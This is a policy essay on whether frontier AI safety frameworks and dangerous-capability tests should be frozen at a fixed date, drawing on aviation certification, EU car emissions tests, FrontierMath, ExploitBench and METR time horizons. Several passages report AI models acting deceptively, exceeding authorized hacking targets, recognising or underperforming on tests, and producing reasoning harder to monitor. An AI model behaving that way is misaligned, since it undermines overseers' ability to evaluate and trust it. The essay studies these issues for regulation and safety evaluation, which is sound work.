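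By then, the declaration also required less of the company. Under version 2.2, crossing the upper threshold would have required at least the ASL-4 security standard, meant to protect the model's weights from state-level attackers. Under version 3.4, crossing it leads to ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, alignment assessments and outside review of the company's reports. Freezing the 2025 text would have kept the stronger requirement, but it might also have made Anthropic less willing to say it had crossed the threshold, for the reason Williams and Freund give.

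On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, although its policy did not require it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost, but this pause is still too short to test that. Anthropic's policy leaves the company free to pause, and the company can also choose when to stop.

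### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind changed its cyber threshold in September 2025, about two months before it released Gemini 3 Pro. The earlier threshold in its Frontier Safety Framework was, in essence, whether a model could help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cut their cost tenfold or more. The new threshold was whether the help was enough to produce additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google said its revised thresholds identified the most serious threats more sharply, and it later concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the new cyber threshold.

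The old measure was flawed because a model could make an attack ten times cheaper but cause little harm if defenders could block it easily, or make an already cheap attack slightly easier and cause a great deal. But an outside tester can estimate an attack's cost more easily than the harm society should expect from it, so the new threshold leaves more to the developer's judgment. If Google had frozen its framework when it began developing Gemini 3 Pro, it would have had to say whether the model met the old cost threshold, and could have published its assessment under the new one alongside. But it would also have kept a threshold that might require safeguards for a model that added little danger.

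OpenAI faced a similar accusation that did not involve a change to its framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as having high cyber capability, and the group read the framework as requiring protections against a model acting outside human control once it reached that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those protections for models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods.

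Freezing the text would not have prevented this dispute, because OpenAI and its critics were reading the same text. In 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly left such cases to the judgment of the chief executive or the officer responsible for the policy, with the wording to be clarified in the next update. In aviation, the certification plan settles much of this before testing starts. An AI developer could likewise record its interpretation of each clause before training the model, when it doesn't yet know which interpretation will suit it.

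OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence on the other side. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters covered the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), and the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI wrote the standard and had a product waiting, but it did not publicly redefine the test so that the model could pass.

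A freeze wouldn't have improved that outcome, and one version could have made it worse. If OpenAI had tightened its alignment tests after it started developing GPT-6.1 Astra, a freeze copied from aviation would have entitled the company to use the older, easier tests for that model. A rule that stops a developer from loosening its standards should still let the developer tighten them.

### Standards that depend on competitors

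Some frameworks tie a developer's safeguards to what its competitors do, so the requirements can change without anyone editing the text. Anthropic's first policy allowed looser requirements only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading toward imminent global catastrophe. The second more broadly allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections and this posed a serious risk to the world, since Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

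OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. If a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements after confirming that the risks had changed and publicly disclosing the adjustment.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy reversed the starting point. Under the older policy, the company began with strong requirements and could relax them if others were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and takes on more if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. The current text covers three situations:

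- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay its work as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their overall level of protection, and delay its own work until it does.
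- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard at a comparable cost, it will try to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the AI research threshold, so each time it reworded that threshold, it also changed when these commitments could apply and when it must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted report. Since the November declaration, the promise to delay has depended largely on whether Anthropic believes it has a clear lead, which it must judge from incomplete information about its rivals.

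A serious argument for clauses like these is that a careful developer that stops while others continue may lose its influence and leave the world no safer. The argument's weakness is that every developer can use it about the others. If each company lowers its protections to match the least careful one, all of them may end up with standards that none would have chosen, and each can honestly say that its own contribution to the risk is small.

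Even if the text of a competitor clause were frozen, the level of protection it requires could change. Suppose a developer froze its framework in July, and a rival released a dangerous model without safeguards in October. By December, the same words might require the developer to give the public less protection than in July. To fix the level of protection, the freeze would have to remove the clause or also fix the assumptions about competitors. Aircraft manufacturers don't need such a clause because the FAA applies its rules to all of them, so none can leave out a smoke detector on the grounds that a competitor has. A binding standard for every frontier developer would likewise remove most of the case for competitor clauses, though some of it could remain if foreign companies were outside the standard's reach.

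### What binds a developer now

California's S.B. 53 is the American law that deals most directly with framework changes. A large frontier developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

This makes changes easier to detect, but nobody has to approve a change or its justification before it takes effect. The deadline for the explanation runs from the change, so a developer could loosen its framework on the first of the month, release a model on the tenth and explain the change on the thirtieth. The eight days between the change and the release in the ASL-3 case would have fallen within the limit. The law can also give a developer a reason to amend its framework early, since breaking it may bring a penalty while changing it requires an explanation.

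Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. A change to the policy may therefore not trigger the Californian duty unless it also changes that framework. Anthropic's own procedure is stricter than the law in one respect, because the company must publish a revised policy by the day it takes effect and record what changed. Its board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The procedure no longer requires any advance notice, whereas the 2025 version required a minimal amount by having changes published before they took effect.

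A waiting period would be a milder remedy than a freeze. If looser wording took effect only 60 days after publication, outsiders would have time to object and the developer could still correct a bad measure. The wait would have kept the ASL-3 change from taking effect in time for the release of Opus 4, but it would have made little difference to the February 2026 rewrite, which Anthropic could have announced earlier. Mowshowitz argues for keeping some way to relax rules, since "if you can never make the rules more lenient", nobody will write strict ones. He wants a much higher bar for changes made when a particular event is pending, and wants companies to accept some real losses even when they think the old rule is foolish.

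The federal testing framework, still unpublished in September 2026, gives outsiders even less information. The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them and make the tests less useful. But it could still publish the hazards, the thresholds and a dated list of revisions. Without that information, if a model fails in March and a similar one passes in June, the public can't tell whether the developer improved the model or the government changed the standard. A developer also can't prove that officials changed the test to catch its product.

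In aviation, the manufacturer has a strong incentive to enforce the freeze. If the FAA tried to apply a later rule without legal grounds, the manufacturer could cite section 21.17 and its own application date. When an AI developer weakens its framework, the people who lose protection are mostly outsiders with no application to cite, and many won't know that the text has changed. Today, the developer's own board could lift any freeze on its framework. To protect the public from the developer, someone other than the developer would have to keep the dated text and have the power to refuse a looser one.

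## Which parts of an evaluation standard can be frozen

An outside body that kept the dated text of a standard would have to decide how detailed to make it. An aircraft's certification basis specifies the amendment level of each paragraph. The equivalent for a frontier model would fix all five parts of the evaluation standard: the hazard, the tasks, the elicitation, the threshold and the consequence. But these parts become outdated at very different rates, and freezing the wrong one can weaken a standard even if its text stays the same.

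The hazard is the easiest part of an evaluation standard to freeze. "The model enables an unskilled person to break into a company's network" will probably still describe a real danger in 2030, because it describes a harm without specifying the technique. A narrower description, such as "the model writes malicious email attachments", would go out of date as soon as attackers changed their methods. Even a well-written list of hazards can only be a minimum, because it can't include dangers that nobody has thought of.

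The consequence can also stay fixed if it describes a result. "No public release until the developer can detect and block hacking requests" still makes sense after attackers learn to get past this year's filters, whereas a rule requiring one particular filter doesn't. Someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI concluded in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's framework. It released a version that refuses advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept attacks, and planned to roll out less restrictive safeguards within weeks so that defenders could do more. A frozen duty to have strong safeguards wouldn't settle how far OpenAI could relax them, so the standard would also have to state what evidence justifies relaxing them.

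### Test tasks wear out

The tasks in an evaluation standard become outdated fastest. Models may become able to solve nearly all of them, the answers may leak into training data, developers may train models specifically for the tasks, or a model may detect that it is being tested. In a test of dangerous ability, near-perfect scores and leaked answers mostly cause false alarms, while training for the tasks and detecting the test can hide a real danger.

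A benchmark can become saturated within months. FrontierMath, run by the research organization Epoch AI, is a collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems. In July 2025, Epoch added a harder level, Tier 4, with 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each condensing weeks of research into a question with a checkable answer, and Epoch suggested that AI might not solve some of them for decades. The best score at launch was about 5% according to a Chinese news report, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026), and 6.3% according to *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved.

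Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of them public, and a score of 97.6% means solving 40 of the other 41. A far better model could solve only one more. A hacking test this close to its maximum score would put every new model over its threshold. This errs on the side of caution, but nobody could tell from the result whether a model needed closer monitoring or should stay off the market. Anthropic had similar trouble with its quick biology tests.

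A strict freeze would also preserve mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven. The launch score comes from the uncorrected version, but repairs to 19 problems can't explain a rise of more than 90 points. The errors could still have mattered a lot if a score had been near a threshold. If all 19 had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 62%. In a hacking test, errors of that kind would make a dangerous model look safe.

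A freeze therefore needs a way to correct errors without favoring anyone. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records one such correction, from January 2026. Epoch found a fault in its grading of one problem and regraded the solutions that earlier models had submitted, so the correction applied to old and new models alike.

Leaks of test material into training data are harder to measure. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, but a model may have read about those vulnerabilities during training. OpenAI therefore built a second test set using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026 and ran two of its models on both sets.

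| Model | ExploitBench | Set from June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Both models did far worse on the recent vulnerabilities. They may have learned about the older ones in training, or the recent ones may be harder, and we can't tell which from these scores. Testing a model trained before either set became public would give a cleaner comparison, if the model were good enough to solve any of the tasks. The new set did make the test informative again, since Astra scored about seven times as high as its predecessor on it, compared with only about a quarter higher on the old set.

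Withholding some problems from a developer also makes it possible to check whether the others have leaked into its models' training. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems that Tier 4 contained before the June corrections. A leak should have helped its models on those 28, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the withheld ones, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On the easier tiers, it did better on the problems OpenAI had access to, solving 52% of them and 42% of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. There was no clear sign of a leak, but a check with so few problems would probably miss a small one.

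Training toward a test matters most when the developer wants the model to behave well on it. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may well respect limits better in general, since it also improved on OpenAI's other tests of this kind, but narrow training on similar situations could also produce a perfect score. The longer a test stays the same, the more chances a developer has to train toward it, even if only by keeping whichever training method scores best.

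Narrow training is a problem because a model's behavior can depend on small details of wording. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites evidence that leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time after minor changes in phrasing or format. A model that refuses every request on a frozen list might comply if one were reworded.

A model that recognizes a test could behave better than it does in use, or deliberately fail at a dangerous task, even if its developer has done nothing to encourage this. In the best-known case of a product recognizing its test, Volkswagen deliberately fitted diesel cars with software that detected a laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. Freezing the tasks makes recognition easier, because descriptions of an old test spread across the internet and into training data.

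Testers can look for signs that a model has recognized a test in the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this method may be getting less reliable. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests with explicit instructions to evade monitoring. Astra still appeared to have trouble concealing the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

### A score that changes its meaning

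Elicitation can affect a score as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules a model must work out by playing. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With a harness that used OpenAI's features for preserving the model's earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9% and cost less to run, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its score from 17.5% to 62.7%.

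Epoch freezes most of the testing conditions for FrontierMath. Every model gets the same prompt and the same limit on how much text it can process, and any program it runs must finish within 30 seconds on hardware typical of 2025. Epoch also specifies the software library versions. Fixing these conditions makes it easier to compare a 2025 model with a 2026 one. But a danger test is meant to find out what an attacker could do with the model now, and attackers can use newer tools than a frozen test allows.

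The invented hacking test has 40 networks, with ten attempts on each and a threshold of 20. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of success on each attempt with the tools available on the freeze date. Its chance on each network is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%, so it breaks into about 13. A year later, someone publishes better tools that double the chance per attempt to 8%. The same model, with unchanged weights, now breaks into about 23 networks.

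If the standard freezes the tools, the model still scores 13, well below the threshold of 20, although any attacker with the new tools could do much better. If the standard allows the new tools but freezes the threshold, a weaker model can reach it. A model that just reaches 20 with the new tools would have broken into only about 12 networks with the old ones.

The second approach makes the test stricter after the freeze, and a developer could object to that. Whether the objection is a good one depends on why the regulator chose 20. If the number was meant to mark a certain level of model ability, it should change when the tools do. If it was meant to mark the point at which too many companies are at risk, it should stay at 20, because those companies face the new tools too.

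ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, clearly labeled. A danger standard could do the same, using a frozen setup to compare models over time and the strongest available setup to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### The car test that stayed still

European regulators have seen what can happen when a test stays the same while the products change. Until 2017, carmakers measured official fuel consumption and CO₂ emissions by running each car on rollers in a laboratory, using a procedure last amended in the 1990s. In 2009, the EU set mandatory limits on average emissions and penalties for manufacturers that exceeded them.

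*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compared official emissions values with fuel records and road tests for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The official average for new cars fell by 30% between 2001 and 2017, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometer, but real emissions fell by only about 10%. The gap between road and laboratory emissions grew from about 8% to 39%.

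Most of the growth in the gap came from manufacturers optimizing for the test and exploiting loopholes, according to several studies that Tietge and colleagues cite. For example, manufacturers reported lower air and rolling resistance for their cars than independent testers measured, and the laboratory used those figures to set the rollers' resistance. A company that reported more realistic figures had to spend more to meet the same limit. The gap tended to jump when a manufacturer brought out a new or heavily redesigned model. Some of the growth came from equipment such as air conditioning, which uses fuel on the road but stays off during the test. Changes in how people drive don't explain the growth.

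The gap stopped growing after 2015, possibly because manufacturers had used up most of the loopholes. Falling diesel sales and weaker pressure from the emissions limits may also have contributed.

From September 2017, the EU phased in a new laboratory test, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure. The test narrowed the gap between official and real-world CO2 values, but the gap then grew again, from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022, according to earlier ICCT work cited in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026). Those figures rely on drivers' own records. Onboard fuel meters, which the EU has required in new cars since 2021, show a larger gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023.

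Plug-in hybrids did much worse, with average emissions on the road in 2023 about five times the official value, mainly because the test procedure assumes that people drive them on electricity far more than they do. The EU adjusted this assumption in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027, but a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections, according to newmobility.news (2026). Even a standard that allows for corrections can end up frozen if enough people benefit from the error.

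The fuel meters may prove more valuable than the new test. According to the European Environment Agency, EU law requires the Commission to use data from the meters to check that laboratory values stay representative. National authorities must also test cars already in use, according to the European Commission. A frozen AI test needs a similar check against what happens after release, such as a count of attacks in which the model helped. Unlike a fuel meter, which records every liter, that count would miss many cases because attackers hide what they do. It would also come too late for a hazard so severe that even one occurrence is unacceptable.

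### Freezing the risk instead of the score

A standard could fix the level of risk that society will tolerate and leave the tasks open. Levy and Perl propose a two-stage approach modeled on aviation, where standards allow a critical function such as flight control to fail no more than once in a billion hours. For an AI system, a public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it covers. The developer would then run a statistical test whose sample size anyone could calculate in advance, and would test the system again against the same limit after each significant update. The limit wouldn't become obsolete as models improve, because it doesn't depend on a particular set of questions.

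A fixed limit on a model's failure rate can require an impractical amount of testing. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 uses, a model that fails at exactly that rate has a 0.999ⁿ chance of getting through n randomly chosen uses without failing. To bring this chance below 5%, the developer needs 2,995 uses without a failure. For a limit of one in a billion, the developer needs about three billion.

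To estimate how often rare failures happen, aircraft manufacturers combine the failure rates of components whose workings they understand, rather than flying for billions of hours. Nobody can yet do that with the internal parts of a large model. Levy and Perl instead suggest fitting a bell curve to a model's confidence scores and estimating the rate of rare failures from its tail. They acknowledge that the scores don't always follow such a curve. For example, when researchers added random typing errors to the text given to language models, the scores often failed the check for a bell curve.

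Their method also covers only accidental failures, not deliberate attacks. This excludes much of what frontier standards are for, because an attacker keeps trying requests until one works instead of picking them at random. An authority could still set a tolerated risk for deliberate misuse, but testers would have to rely on expert judgment to decide whether a model met it.

The required confidence level is easier to freeze. Suppose a model passes only if it can break into fewer than half of all company networks of a certain kind, and it is tested on a random sample of 40. A model that breaks into 18 seems to pass, but a model that could break into exactly half of all such networks would score 18 or lower about a third of the time. If the standard requires 95% confidence that the true rate is below half, the model can break into no more than 14 of the 40, or 35%. With a sample of 400, it could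 break into as many as 183, or 46%. A developer that believes its model is safe then has a reason to pay for a larger test. Without the confidence requirement, a developer with a dangerous model might prefer a small test and hope for a lucky result.

Much of the procedure can stay fixed too. A standard can specify who runs the test, which model snapshot they test, who sees the raw results, how to correct errors and when to replace tasks. These rules don't become outdated as models improve. But a good procedure can still produce a useless result if the tasks are bad, so the tasks have to change without changing the standard.

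### New questions, same difficulty

Exam boards face this problem every year. They write new questions so that candidates can't memorize the old ones, but a pass should mean the same thing each time. One solution is test equating, which adjusts scores for differences in difficulty, often using secret questions, called anchor items, that are repeated from one year's paper to the next.

Suppose last year's candidates averaged 60% on both the anchor items and the other questions. This year's candidates also average 60% on the anchors, but 66% on the other questions. The matching anchor scores suggest that the two groups are equally able, so the new questions are probably easier, and the board should raise the pass mark. If this year's candidates had averaged 66% on the anchors as well, the board would conclude that they were better and leave the pass mark alone.

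Testers of AI models have an advantage over exam boards because they can give the same snapshot both versions of a test. Its weights don't change between the two, and it won't remember the first. If three older snapshots break into 12, 16 and 20 of the old networks but only 9, 12 and 15 of the new ones, the new networks are harder. A threshold of 15 on the new set then marks about the same ability as 20 on the old one, and leaving it at 20 would have loosened the standard. The lower number might look to an outsider like a change in the standard, so the tester could publish the older snapshots' scores to show why the number changed.

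Anchor items are still useful because they can reveal leaks. If a new model does much better on the anchors than its results on the fresh tasks would predict, it may have seen the anchors in training. The tester should then drop them and rely on the older snapshots.

Even quite different tests can share a common scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one measure so that people can compare models over time. But models have different strengths. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. A new set of tasks may therefore be harder for one company's models than for another's. Testers should compare the old and new versions of the test on snapshots from several developers.

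Testers also have to finish the replacement while models still get middling scores on the old test, and good tasks can take experts weeks to write. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a test of 68 mathematics problems that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on it with a budget of $300 per problem but had a nearly perfect score on Tier 4, so these results give almost no information about where a threshold on one test would fall on the other.

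### Certainty and how to game it

The EU AI Act allows evaluation tools to change and requires them to be state of the art. A developer could therefore hardly keep relying on ExploitBench after its model scored 100%. It would also struggle to defend a harness that produced a score of 62.7% from a model capable of 99.9%.

The disadvantage is that nobody can be sure in advance which tools will count. A developer might learn shortly before a release that researchers have published a better test. A regulator could insist on the test that a model is most likely to fail, and a developer could choose whichever recent test makes its model look safest. The Act also requires standardized protocols, which limits this freedom, but a protocol usually takes time to become standard and by then may no longer be the state of the art.

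*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines this choice for frontier AI regulation as a whole. A specific rule might require developers to follow a particular test protocol, while a principle might simply require a model to be safe and secure. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and probably moving toward rules over time.

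Their recommendation assumes that the risks are poorly understood and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. It also depends heavily on close oversight. If nobody outside the company can check its work, the company alone judges whether it has followed a principle such as Anthropic's promise to match attackers' effort.

The old European car test shows the weakness of relying on rules that are easy to check. Regulators specified the test in detail, and any laboratory could repeat it. This made it easy to freeze and enforce, but it also let manufacturers learn exactly which conditions to optimize for.

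Some rules are much harder to game than others. A developer that knows the 40 networks can train its model to fail on them. It gains far less from knowing that an independent tester will use secret networks and the strongest available tools, and will require 95% confidence. To be sure of passing, the developer would have to hide the model's hacking ability almost everywhere.

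## When a freeze would start and how long it could last

An aircraft manufacturer starts the freeze by filing an application. Nobody applies for permission to build a frontier model, so a law would have to tie the freeze to some other event in the model's development. The table lists five possible events, using an invented schedule for one model.

| Event | Date | What the developer has committed | What anyone can know about the model |
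|---|---|---|---|
| Notification to an authority | 15 December | A budget and reserved chips | Its planned size |
| Start of the training run | 1 January | The design and the data, but almost none of the computing time | Its design, and a forecast of how well it will predict text |
| End of training | 1 May | The whole cost of training | Whatever tests of the finished weights reveal |
| First internal use | 15 May | The same, plus staff work that relies on the model | Test results and some experience of using it |
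| Market release | 1 August | Safeguards, contracts and launch plans as well | Everything except how the public will use it |

### Dates before the model exists

Freezing the rules at the start of the training run best fits aviation's reason for freezing them early, because the developer is about to spend money it can't get back. But at that point the model is still mostly a plan, and a regulator can learn far less from it than from a three-view drawing of an aircraft. Developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting which skills it will have, such as finding software flaws.

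The developer also controls this date. It could start a small run to secure the current rules and expand it later, or describe a new run as the continuation of an old one. It can also delay a run. Anthropic is delaying its next pre-training run by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a model in which this delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

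Notification at least leaves a dated record outside the company, and the EU already requires it. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. A run of 10²⁷ operations at a steady pace passes that threshold after 1% of the work, so the duty arises very early in training or before it starts. The provider may argue that its model doesn't belong in the regulated class, but if the Commission disagrees, the obligations apply from when the model met the threshold, so arguing doesn't delay the date.

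### Filing early to keep old rules

A provider might still get older rules by notifying early. American land-use law has dealt with this problem for decades. In most states, a landowner is protected from a zoning change only after getting a permit and spending substantial money in reliance on it. Washington State instead fixes the rules when the owner applies for a building permit. Its Supreme Court chose that date in *Hull v. Hunt* (1958) because it wanted a definite date, not an inquiry into how much each owner had already done. In Texas, the rules in force at a project's first permit application generally govern its later permits too.

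An owner who hears that the city plans to lower the height limit can therefore apply before the council votes. The Washington court thought the cost of preparing plans would discourage speculative applications, and the legislature later required the application to be complete. Texas lets cities set an expiry date for projects that make no progress within five years.

Notifying an authority about an AI model costs much less than drawing up plans for a building. A developer that expected a stricter hacking test in March could notify the authority of three models in February and decide later which to train. To prevent this, the authority could require each notification to identify one training run, with its planned computing power and data. It could also cancel the notification if the run didn't start within a month.

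A short time limit would have a greater effect if it ran from the day of filing, as in aviation. In the hypothetical schedule, a three-month limit would expire on 15 March, before the developer had a finished model to test.

### Dates after the model exists

At the end of training, testers can examine the model itself. Anthropic chose this point for a voluntary rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use the model in research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes this rule in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and criticizes it as far too weak.

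However, a developer can dispute when training ended. Several rounds of further training follow pre-training, and any of them could be the last. A developer could declare the model finished the day before a stricter test took effect, then resume training. One remedy is for the developer to give the authority a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string that almost certainly changes if even one weight does. The freeze would then cover only the snapshot that produces that string, much as nobody may alter an aircraft between the manufacturer's tests and the FAA's. How much retraining should make a model lose its date depends on what counts as a new model, which is a separate question.

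Some dangers begin with internal use. Someone could steal the weights before release, or employees could use the model to speed up AI research. One of Amodei's (2026) principles for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is that companies should complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. A law like that would have to define first internal use anyway. But outsiders can't see when it happens, and a company could describe months of ordinary work as testing. European law already covers some internal use. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights.

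A market release is easy for anyone to verify, but a freeze that starts on release day does not help the developer prepare for the release. A cutoff based on release date also rewards developers for releasing a model early, perhaps before they have finished testing it. Under the EU AI Act, for example, providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while the obligations applied immediately to newer models. Rushing a release to meet a cutoff is more harmful than a landowner's rush to file plans, because it exposes the public to the model.

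The choice also depends on whom the freeze protects. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. A freeze starting at release would not have covered that change, but one starting at the end of training very probably would have. Google DeepMind changed its cyber threshold about two months before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, and even a freeze from the end of training might not have covered that change. A freeze meant to stop developers from loosening their own standards should therefore start at notification, when they know least about which wording will suit them. A freeze that protects developers from stricter government tests should start only when the developer records a finished snapshot, because until then nobody can check what the older tests would let through.

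### How fast models outgrow a standard

People write a test with the models of their day in mind. If a developer can use that test for a model it finishes much later, the model may be far more capable than anything the test writers considered. METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of this gap in capability.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the 50% time horizon is measured. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises, and the horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures difficulty rather than how long the model works, since models usually finish much faster than people. A model's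 success rate can also vary widely among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found for METR that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours and estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/3.6) over T months. The last column of the table uses a longer doubling time, close to the 196.5 days that METR (2026) calculated in January for the longer-run trend.

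| Age of the standard | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | A 27-hour horizon becomes | Growth, doubling every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours | 1.9 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 270 hours | 3.6 times |
| 3 years | 1,000 times | 14 years of full-time work | 46 times |
| 5 years | 100,000 times | 1,400 years of full-time work | 600 times |

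The choice of trend makes little difference for a three-month freeze. Over five years, the two trends give results that differ by a factor of more than 170, but the standard would be badly out of date under either one.

The bottom rows aren't forecasts, because nobody has a task that takes one person 1,400 years, and a horizon that long is meaningless. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". METR's tasks are self-contained, while people usually work with others on projects that take months. Nobody has defined how much help from a manager a model with a three-year horizon would get.

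Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A thousandfold increase from 27 hours could be harder or easier than the previous thousandfold increase.

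The trend has proved more robust than the individual measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the 3.6-month doubling time is off by 10% either way, the time horizon could grow by a factor of anywhere from about 36,000 to 375,000 over five years, but the factor over three months stays between 1.7 and 1.9.

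Growth could also speed up, as it already has at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's plausible range for that acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times. Growth is hard to forecast even a few months ahead. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after one new model had scored about 12 hours, she considered her forecasts much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). METR's November update reported 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, close to her January prediction.

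### Why a longer horizon is not the same as more risk

METR's tasks cover a narrow range of work, and most have answers that a computer can check. Time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, according to METR's January note. The November update added tasks that call for judgment, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

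Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the extrapolations also exaggerate what models can do in real jobs. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the trend-based estimates are 33 times the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If danger grew at that slower pace, a longer freeze would be tolerable. The argument is good for research projects with vague goals but weaker for hacking, because stealing a marked file from a network is a self-contained task with an obvious result, much like the tasks on which METR measures rapid growth.

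Even for hacking, risk doesn't rise in proportion to the horizon. Suppose the easiest way into one type of power-station network takes an expert 40 hours. Raising a model's horizon from 5 hours to 10 would add little risk to the station, but raising it from 27 to 40, which takes about two months at the current rate, would give the model an even chance of getting in. The harm that follows also depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and whether the operators have fixed the flaw. A regulator can therefore use the growth table to judge how quickly the assumptions behind an old test are likely to fail, but not how dangerous a model is.

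### How long testing takes

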